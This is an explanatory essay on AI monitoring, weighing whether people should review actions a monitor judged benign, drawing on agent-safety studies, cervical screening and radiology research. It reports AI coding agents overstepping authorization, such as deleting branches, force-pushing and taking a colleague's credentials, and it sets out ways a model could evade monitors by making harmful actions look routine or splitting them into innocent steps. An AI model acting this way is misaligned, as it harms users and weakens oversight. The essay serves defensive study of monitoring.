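# Should AI monitors show people the anomalies they have judged benign?

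## What it means for a monitor to judge something benign

An AI monitor is an automated system, usually an AI model itself, that reads a stream of activity and decides which parts a person needs to see. Companies use monitors to check AI agents' work, network traffic and bank payments, and hospitals use them to check medical scans. In all of these settings, the monitor clears far more than it flags, and the people in charge rarely look at what it cleared. Several of these fields have evidence on whether people should review some of the cleared material, and which part.

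Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software commands, to delete an old remote branch, which is a separate line of work stored on the team's shared server. A first automated check flags the agent's command because a deletion there is hard to undo. A second check reads the session more carefully, finds the developer's request and lets the command through. No person learns about the flag. That does no harm if the agent picked the right branch, but if it confused two branches with similar names, a colleague's work may be gone.

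That case is invented, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar logged incident. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete. Anthropic now has a two-stage monitor that would block this command because the request was so vague. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the monitor allows a remote branch to be deleted only if the user has named both the operation and its target. The monitor still has to judge whether the user's words cover the command, and it can be wrong.

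### From score to verdict

Most monitors follow roughly the same steps. The monitor reads an item, such as a command, a transcript or a payment, and scores how suspicious it looks. Items that score below a threshold pass. Items above it may get a slower second look that takes in more context, after which the system blocks the item, sends it to a person, or dismisses it as benign. The system then logs some or all of this.

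The effect of a dismissal depends on when the monitor runs. Claude Code checks a command before running it, so a dismissal lets the command run. Other monitors work offline, reading transcripts of what an agent has already done. When they dismiss an action, nobody hears about it, even though it has already taken effect.

People cannot review most benign verdicts, if only for lack of time. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The transcripts came mostly from evaluations and training, not from customers' ordinary use. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed. The search found four incidents, involving seven runs, that Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious. A person who spent one minute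 on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. A minute would also be far too short, since the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

People's attention is also limited. Before Claude Code had an automated check, it asked users to approve commands one at a time. Where it still does, they approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although the figure does not prove carelessness, since most of those commands were probably safe. Showing people every verdict would make them do the reading that the monitor is meant to do for them.

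### Three piles

A monitor sorts everything it reads into three groups. The flagged group, which is usually tiny, holds what the monitor blocked or passed on to a person. Anthropic's offline monitoring of its internal agents sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is.

The second pile holds items that a first check marked as suspicious and a later check judged benign, as with the deleted branch. If one of these items is harmful, the system had already picked it out and then let it go. Outsiders know little about how often that happens. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful behavior, but not how many of those transcripts pass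 the later filters and reach a reviewer. People make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flawed training environments as false alarms after automated monitors had flagged them, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The never-flagged pile is by far the largest, with about 472 million of the 481 million transcripts in the search. Unless the system kept the scores that fell below the threshold, a reviewer has little to go on in choosing where to start. Kinds of harm that the monitor's designers did not foresee are likely to end up in this pile.

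Activity that no monitor read belongs to none of the three piles, although people easily confuse it with the never-flagged items. Claude Code approves most file reads and most edits inside the working directory without calling its classifier, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents checks only 0.2% of one broad class of traffic, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic initially missed the fourth incident because of a similar gap. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access, and the incident came to light only when staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The remedy for unread activity is wider coverage, because showing people more of the monitor's dismissals would not have revealed an incident that no monitor had dismissed.

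### Likelihood, severity and confidence

The word "benign" can cover three judgments. Likelihood is the probability that the item is harmful, which in this case means that the developer did not want the branch deleted. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Losing the only copy of a month's work is much worse than losing a branch that three colleagues have copied to their laptops. Confidence is how sure the monitor is of its verdict, which depends on both the estimate and the evidence behind it. A monitor might put the chance of harm at 3% because it has a long history of similar commands, about 3% of which went wrong. It might also put it at 3% because it lacks the one fact that would settle the matter and is guessing. A second look from a person is much more useful when the monitor is guessing.

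A sensible verdict depends on both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A 3% chance of wiping a production database needs a person's attention, while the same chance of overwriting a scratch file does not. Anthropic scored severity separately when it regraded coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The severity scale ran from 0, for a reversible action inside the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, with damage such as deleting rows from a production database at 7. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. If a monitor combines everything into one score, a later reader cannot tell whether a low score meant that the user wanted the action or that it could do little damage.

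Distinguishing severity from likelihood also helps locate a monitor's mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the Claude Code classifier judged the severity correctly, identifying a danger such as a deletion or the overwriting of shared history. It misjudged the likelihood because it treated a loosely related remark by the user as permission.

A monitor can also be confident in a false judgment. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested new offline monitors that read such reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that no real harm was taking place. A monitor misled in this way has no obvious reason to report doubt. If it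 also states high confidence, it has made a confident error, which is the hardest kind to catch for any scheme that relies on the monitor's own doubts.

### Keeping a record and showing it

A system can log every dismissal without anyone reading the log. Claude Code has a tab of recently blocked actions, where the user can let the agent retry one, but Anthropic's guide describes no similar tab for actions the classifier cleared. A cleared command stays in the session's transcript, perhaps collapsed into a line such as "Ran 3 shell commands", so the user could find it but would have to search without being prompted to look.

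Storing records takes far less effort than reading them, so a company can reasonably record all of its monitor's dismissals and show people very few. If it keeps no record, it can't choose to review them later. From May 2025 until April 2026, a misapplied setting switched off Anthropic's filters against biological weapons content for its outside contractors, across about 133 million exchanges. The same setting also switched off the logging of what the filters would have caught, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran a newer model over them, which marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of which came from the company's own teams, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse.

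### Two ways to count the misses

A verdict has four possible outcomes. The monitor can flag a harmful item (a true positive) or a harmless one (a false positive), and it can dismiss a harmless item (a true negative) or a harmful one (a false negative). The false negatives are the reason to look at dismissed items, and there are two common ways to express how many there are.

In cervical screening, for example, laboratory staff examine smears of cells under a microscope, report a small share as abnormal and clear the rest. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for health officials dealing with a failing laboratory, describes a hypothetical laboratory that screens 1,000 smears and finds 20 positives. A second reading of the other 980 finds 5 more. The example treats all 20 original positives as correct.

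| | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first reading | 20 | 0 |
| Dismissed at first reading | 5 | 975 |

The base rate, the share of all smears that are abnormal, is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. The false negative rate, the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory dismissed, is 5 in 25, or 20%. The false omission rate, the share of dismissed smears that are abnormal, is the same 5 smears out of 980, or about 0.5%.

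This laboratory would miss one in five abnormal smears even though 99.5% of its dismissals were correct. The CDC puts the lowest miss rate that manual screening can achieve at about 5% and advises further investigation above 20%, so the laboratory would be right at the threshold for investigation.

The gap between the two measures comes from the base rate. The false omission rate equals the base rate times the false negative rate, divided by the share of items dismissed. For the smears that is 0.025 × 0.20 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.005. When harm is rare, the false omission rate is low however badly the monitor performs. A laboratory that called all 1,000 smears normal without looking would still be right 97.5% of the time, even though its false negative rate would be 100%. If abnormal smears were a hundred times rarer, a laboratory that missed one in five would still be correct in 99.995% of its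 dismissals. Serious misbehavior by AI agents may be rarer still. The seven runs that Anthropic found among 481 million transcripts come to about one in 69 million, though its search may have missed others.

In 1993 a federal survey found substantial deficiencies in a Rhode Island hospital's cervical screening laboratory. The hospital temporarily closed the laboratory and began a review of almost 30,000 smears, which found that the laboratory had been correct in 99.4% of cases. CDC cites the episode as evidence that rereading everything is rarely productive, which is a fair judgment about effort. But the 99.4% figure does not show what share of the abnormal smears the laboratory had missed.

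Rereading a slide can correct what CDC calls laboratory errors, where the first reader overlooked abnormal cells, but not sampling errors, where the abnormal cells never reached the slide. The same limit applies to AI monitors whose designers restrict what they see. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it removes the results that tools return to the agent, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the classifier's decision. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. A person who sees only what the monitor saw may well make the same mistake.

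### What people could see

People have time to review only a small fraction of the items that a monitor has read and dismissed. The question is which of those items, or what information about them, people should see, and whether reviewing them would catch enough missed harm to justify taking attention away from the items already flagged.

Surfacing means showing a person a dismissed item or information about dismissed items. It can take three forms. A residual queue is a list of dismissed items, usually ranked by how much suspicion remains, which reviewers work down looking for missed harm. A random audit sample contains dismissed items that the system picks at random, with known probabilities, so that reviewers can estimate how many dismissals were wrong. A confidence report gives the monitor's own confidence in a single dismissal or a group of them.

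## The case for showing dismissed anomalies

The argument for showing people some of the anomalies a monitor has dismissed rests on four premises. The first is that some dismissed anomalies are harmful. The second is that the harmful ones are concentrated among those the monitor was unsure about, so a person can find them without reading everything. The third is that a person would recognize some of them as harmful. The fourth is that the harm this prevents outweighs the time spent reviewing. All four must hold, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

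Claude Code's auto mode, the two-stage monitor described above, is a good test case because Anthropic has published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. The difference between these rates shows how much harm the monitor first flagged and then cleared.

### How much harm gets through

Auto mode sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder to a first stage that is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs only yes or no. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same text before deciding, so it has no information that the first stage lacked.

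In March 2026 Anthropic reported that, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

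Other tests find that monitors approve harmful actions, though the rates depend heavily on the tasks. OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode is a reviewing agent that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox, its normal restricted work area. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 720 reached the reviewer and it approved 713. The same reviewer approved about one in ten synthetic cases of overeager actions.

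Auto mode did much worse when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made the user's instructions deliberately vague about which resources the agent could touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they judged 253 actions taken under such instructions and found that 81% of the harmful ones went ahead. More than a third of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful actions among the 160 it did check. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they do show that a miss rate measured on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

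### Where the misses gather

Auto mode's published rates allow an estimate of how its misses divide between the two dismissed piles. Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage flags about 850 and the second stage clears all but 40 of those, leaving about 810 in the flagged-then-cleared pile. The second stage also accounts for most of the misses. The miss rate on overeager actions rises from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after the second, so about 10.4 of every 17 misses, or 60%, are actions that the first stage had flagged. For the synthetic leaks, the share is 68%.

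The share of harmful actions in each pile depends on the base rate, which Anthropic does not give. The table shows what would happen to a million actions if one in 10,000 were harmful.

| | Actions | Harmful actions | One harmful action in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,100 | 83 | 50 |
| Flagged, then cleared | 81,000 | 10.4 | 7,800 |
| Never flagged | 915,000 | 6.6 | 139,000 |

A reviewer who picks items at random from those flagged and then cleared would find harm about 18 times as often as one who picks from those never flagged, whatever base rate is assumed. The premise holds to this extent, because disagreement between the two stages is a kind of doubt, and most of the known misses are among items on which the stages disagreed. But only one in 7,800 of the flagged-then-cleared items would be harmful, so a reviewer who read 100 of them every working day would expect to find a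 harmful one about every 16 weeks.

These figures are rough. Only about nine of the 52 overeager actions got through, and about five of those had been through the second stage. With numbers that small, the rate of harmful actions in the pile could plausibly be anywhere from one in 19,000 to one in 4,000, even if the base rate were exactly right. Anthropic also took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those seem more likely to belong in the never-flagged pile, so the 60% may be too high.

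Anthropic has since tested newer versions. In August 2026 it reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one experiment. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. These results don't separate the classifier's stages, so they can't replace the March figures in the calculation.

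The assumed base rate is the weakest number in the table. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions in five months, many of them deliberate tests. That is one in tens of thousands, although it counts conversations instead of single actions and leaves out whatever the monitor missed. Milder overreach is far more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. In about a tenth of these episodes, the agent had acted beyond the scope of its task, or roughly once every 12 or 13 sessions.

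The rate of unwanted behavior also varies with the situation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut real coding sessions off midway and had another model continue them towards a chosen temptation. In one scenario, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's valid credentials sat in a nearby file, and the three agents tested took the credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Across all three scenarios, the rate ranged from 1% to 94%. An average base rate can therefore hide a few situations where cleared items deserve much more attention.

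### Whether a person would notice

A person can catch a wrongly cleared action only if they have information the monitor lacked or judge the same facts better. For some of auto mode's misses, the user has that information. In one example from Anthropic, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change awaiting review, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The user knows at once whether they meant that, while a security analyst elsewhere in the company would have to infer it, much as the classifier did.

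Knowing the answer doesn't help a user who isn't paying attention. In one Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands placed in their approval prompts. Developers in Tang and colleagues' study noticed when agents overreached, but it included only episodes in which developers objected, so it can't show how many they overlooked.

Even an attentive user would not catch some of the other misses, because the harm is not visible in the command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differs. When auto mode guarded the agent, using an OpenAI model as its classifier, 63% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. A stricter AI approver that also relied on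 the text stopped more of the harm, but it blocked 62% of the harmless twins.

Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace first and gave the approver a short report of what had changed. With that report, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and only 1% of the twins. They tested AI approvers, not people, but a person reading only the command text would face the same problem. A dismissed command is much easier to judge if the reviewer can see which files it changed and what it tried to send over the network.

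### When a look is worth its cost

An item is worth surfacing when the expected saving from showing it exceeds the cost of looking at it:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability that the item is harmful, r is the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful item, L is the loss averted by catching it, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose an engineer whose time costs $90 an hour needs two minutes to check a cleared command, so that c is $3, and would catch half of the harmful commands, saving $10,000 each time. For an average item in the flagged-then-cleared pile, p is 1 in 7,800. The expected saving is $10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 7,800, or about 64 cents, so reviewing the item costs nearly five times what it is expected to save.

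With the same p, r and c, reviewing a command from the flagged-then-cleared pile breaks even when the possible loss is about $47,000. A command that could destroy $200,000 worth of production data is worth showing, because the expected saving is nearly $13. The break-even loss would rise to about $172,000 if the engineer caught only 13.6% of the harmful commands instead of half. For the never-flagged pile, it is about $830,000 even if the engineer catches half. These estimates assume that dangerous-looking commands in a pile are as likely to be harmful as the others, and nobody has published figures on that.

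Showing people every anomaly that a monitor flagged and then cleared would waste their time, but showing them the most consequential ones could be worthwhile. Some users of auto mode already reason this way. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says he goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Most mistakes are much less serious. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 90.5% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

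Timing affects L as well. If auto mode clears a command and it runs, a person who sees it an hour later can restore a deleted branch from a colleague's copy but cannot take back a password that has left the company. Wu and colleagues observed this with a system that let the agent act first and then showed the agent a summary of its changes so it could undo them. On one of their benchmarks, that system ended in harm 21.2% of the time, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval step, because the agent could not recall credentials once it had sent them. A late review can still be useful if it helps correct the monitor, which otherwise gets no feedback on the items it clears.

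The term c includes the harm done by false alarms as well as the reviewer's time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule, which OpenAI's engineers use to decide which bugs an automated code reviewer should mention. The rule multiplies the chance that a finding is correct by the savings from catching the bug, then subtracts the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. False alarms do damage because developers stop using a noisy tool. Within OpenAI, developers change their code after about 53% of the tool's comments. By contrast, in a pile with one harmful item in 7,800, almost everything a person saw would be a false alarm.

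The term r is easy to forget because people naturally send reviewers whatever looks most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which fifth of 720 answers to review, when half the answers were wrong. One ranked the answers by risk alone, and the other also considered severity and how easily a reviewer could fix the error. Both selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of those chosen by the fuller score, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk alone. The study used a rule to decide which errors were fixable and involved no human reviewers. The fuller score also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were the hardest to fix, and a company worried about rare disasters might not accept that.

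### Confident errors

In the worked example, a potential $10,000 loss justifies a review only if the item has at least a 1 in 1,700 chance of being harmful, which is nearly five times the average for the flagged-then-cleared pile. To find such items, a system has to rank the pile, and the monitor's own confidence is the obvious way to do it. But then the premise that misses are concentrated where the monitor was unsure has to hold within the pile as well as between the two piles, and it is much weaker within the pile.

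A model's confidence carries some information about whether it is right. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators. Sending the least confident half of the items to a person lowered the error rate on the remaining items for every model, though some models improved far more than others. But all six general-purpose models were overconfident.

AI models make many of their errors with high confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), models chose the better of two answers and stated a probability for each choice. GPT-6 had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 25% to 41% of its errors, depending on the benchmark. For JEV, a cheaper model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, the share was 12% to 21%. JEV's confidence was also less useful for telling its errors from its correct verdicts when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written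 one. A randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 84% of the time when the two answers matched in style, but 76% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make fewer confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares models that screen text for unsafe content. It reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate, had a substantially higher rate of wrong calls made with over 90% confidence than the model the paper proposes.

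Auto mode's misses look like errors of this kind, since in most of those examined the classifier wrongly treated a loosely related remark, or the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, as permission. Anthropic does not report how confident the classifier was in these cases. Its confidence may have been low in some of them, but the explanation gives little reason to expect that. Anthropic also tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

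A monitor can also make confident errors about new kinds of harm. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) distinguishes "known unknowns", errors that a model makes with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", errors that it makes with high confidence. In its example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier can learn to rely on color, and it will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Reviewing only the images it was least sure about would not reveal these errors. Similarly, a monitor whose examples of data theft all involve uploads to outside servers may confidently clear an agent that leaks data by another route.

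A second model may not help much, because models tend to share their confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 12 errors that JEV made on one set of items with a confidence of 0.89 to 0.95. When three other language models judged the same 12 items, 33 of their 36 verdicts repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the models erred independently, about 18 would be expected to do so.

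An adversary can make all of this worse. If people review only the doubtful clearances, an attacker has an incentive to make a harmful action look routine, so that the monitor clears it with high confidence. The attacker may be an outsider who plants instructions in a file, or it may be the agent itself. Anthropic keeps the agent's own messages away from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its actions, but this doesn't help when the action itself looks ordinary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could send OpenAI's reviewing agent a request that looks benign, or could do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker could split a harmful change into several commands that each seem innocent. A queue ranked by doubt offers little protection against these attacks and would steer reviewers away from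 them.

### Reasons for clearing

Simple consistency checks can find errors that a review of a model's least certain outputs would miss. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) reports that such checks on a video model, such as whether a detected object flickers in and out between frames, caught errors as high as the 94th percentile of the model's confidence.

If a monitor reasons before clearing an item, its written reason could serve a similar purpose. Suppose auto mode records that it allowed a force-push because the user had said to clean up the pull request. A person, or even a simple rule, can compare the action with the request and see that the user never mentioned overwriting history. The system could then show people the consequential actions that the monitor cleared by inferring permission and leave out those the user explicitly requested, regardless of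 the monitor's stated confidence.

There is some evidence that using the monitor's recorded reasons to choose which dismissed anomalies to show would pick out riskier ones. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorized to do. It never overstepped with the statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Actions taken under vague authority are more often wrong, and a recorded reason shows how vague the authority was.

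The style of a written explanation can also help reveal errors. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examines models that labeled classroom talk and explained each label. Using only the explanations, a detector identified wrong labels with an F1 score of about 0.83. F1 combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Explanations of correct labels tended to be short and to tie the label to something in the text. According to the paper, this difference may shrink as models become more fluent, because wrong explanations will then read more like right ones.

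How much a recorded reason reveals depends on what the format allows the model to report. In an experiment in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four models checked answers against records, and 24 of the answers contained a fault that the supplied record did not show. When the models had no way to report a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini passed 23 of the 24 without comment. When the researchers added a code for such conflicts, Gemini used it on 14 of the faults and passed only 10 without comment. It used the code on just one correct answer. The other models rarely used the code (GPT-5.5 twice, Gemma three times and Claude never), so providing a place to record doubts does not guarantee that a model will use it.

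Doctors already give reasons of this sort when they override prescribing software's warnings about dangerous drug combinations, choosing each reason from a menu. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides and judged 158 of them, or 32%, inappropriate. The most common reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended", from which a later reader learns almost nothing about the patient. Another 16% of the time, doctors gave the reason that the patient had already tolerated the combination, which resembles auto mode's mistake of treating one earlier approval as lasting consent. Doctors wrote an explanation in their own words in fewer than 4% of cases. To be useful, a monitor's reasons would need to include the specific fact that settled the matter, such as the user's exact words.

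Even good reasons solve only part of the problem. Auto mode's first stage answers with a single word, so the actions it never flags have no reasons to read. A reason can also be accurate when the action is harmful. In one of Wu and colleagues' test tasks, a user asks the agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate". Auto mode allows the command, which also deletes three tables. Anyone checking the reason would find that the user had requested exactly this command. The sign of trouble was that the database file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

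## What people do with a queue of mostly harmless items

The main objection to showing people dismissed anomalies is that they may also dismiss a harmful one. The decision rule above includes r, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful item, which was mostly set at one half in the worked example. People who check long runs of harmless material often do worse than that, and they tend to do worse still as harmful items become rarer. Dismissed anomalies are an extreme case of such material, and reviewers also know that the monitor has already judged them benign.

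### Approving commands by the dozen

The closest evidence from agent monitoring is the experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

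The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (14%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The important figure for surfacing is how many of the classifier's misses the testers caught. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked 6 of these, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones the classifier blocked. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize. With r at 5%, the break-even loss for reviewing a flagged-then-cleared command in the earlier example rises from $47,000 to about $450,000.

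A reviewer whose job is to look for harm would probably do better than these testers, who were busy with a coding task, had no reason to expect a threat, and had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic wanted to know whether its classifier is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. The experiment tested that well, but it didn't include anyone who had been told to look for dangerous commands.

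Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some approve by hand because the work is risky, so inattention may not explain the whole gap.

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and they concern choices on which the user probably has an opinion. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people rarely, and about things they can judge.

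People who get too many requests also find ways to stop them. This is one effect of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings because so many have turned out not to matter. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Reviewers with a long queue of harmless items could take similar shortcuts, such as closing items in bulk.

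### Why people miss rare things

Even people who are paying attention miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect (prevalence is the medical term for the base rate). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who had no training in screening. The volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Tools appeared in half of the images in one condition and in no more than 2% in another. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools in the first condition and 30% in the second, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

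Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, where 14 radiologists had agreed to take part. The added cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 added cases, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours.

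The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, every reader found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible in these images. Besides the difference in prevalence, the readers in the session knew they were in an experiment, and no patient's care depended on their answers. If anything, that should have made them less careful.

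Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people decide whether an item is harmful, separates two sources of error. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before calling an item harmful. Someone who raises the criterion misses more harmful items but gives fewer false alarms.

It is often reasonable to require stronger evidence before judging an item harmful when harm is rare. Suppose a warning sign is 50 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. If half the items are harmful, an item with that sign has a 98% chance of being harmful. If one item in 7,800 is harmful, as estimated earlier for items that were flagged and then cleared, the chance is only about 0.6%. A reviewer who asks only whether an item is probably harmful will therefore clear almost everything, including items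 that could do enough harm to justify a check.

A higher criterion may not explain all the cancers the radiologists missed in the clinic. Under the usual equal-variance model, a change in criterion large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%. In Evans and colleagues' study, the false alarm rate fell only to 20%. That figure is imprecise because it comes from just 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. In Kunar and colleagues' model, people both want more evidence and stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

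The shift in criterion appears across many tasks. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that lower prevalence raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations. They found no reliable change in sensitivity or difference between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because weaker results went unpublished, so the true average is probably somewhat smaller.

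Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless. A review tool that confirms each correct clearance could therefore teach people to expect only harmless items.

Most of these experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, far higher than the likely prevalence of harmful items among those a monitor dismisses. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined rarer targets, using data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A rate of one in 7,800 is about a twelfth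 of that lower cutoff. Harmful agent actions also come in many kinds, each rarer than harmful actions overall. The game data can't provide a detection rate for agent monitoring, but they suggest that people reviewing long queues of mostly harmless items would be prone to miss the rare harmful ones.

### What a "benign" verdict does to the next reader

When people review items that a monitor has labeled harmless, anchoring and automation bias make that label hard to ignore. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgment with too little checking.

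Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how an AI's mistakes affected ten readers from the UK's national breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without help, then examined the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

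Eye tracking suggested that the readers also searched these images a little less actively, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The AI had left the cancer unmarked without labelling the breast healthy, and an explicit "benign" label might have had a stronger effect.

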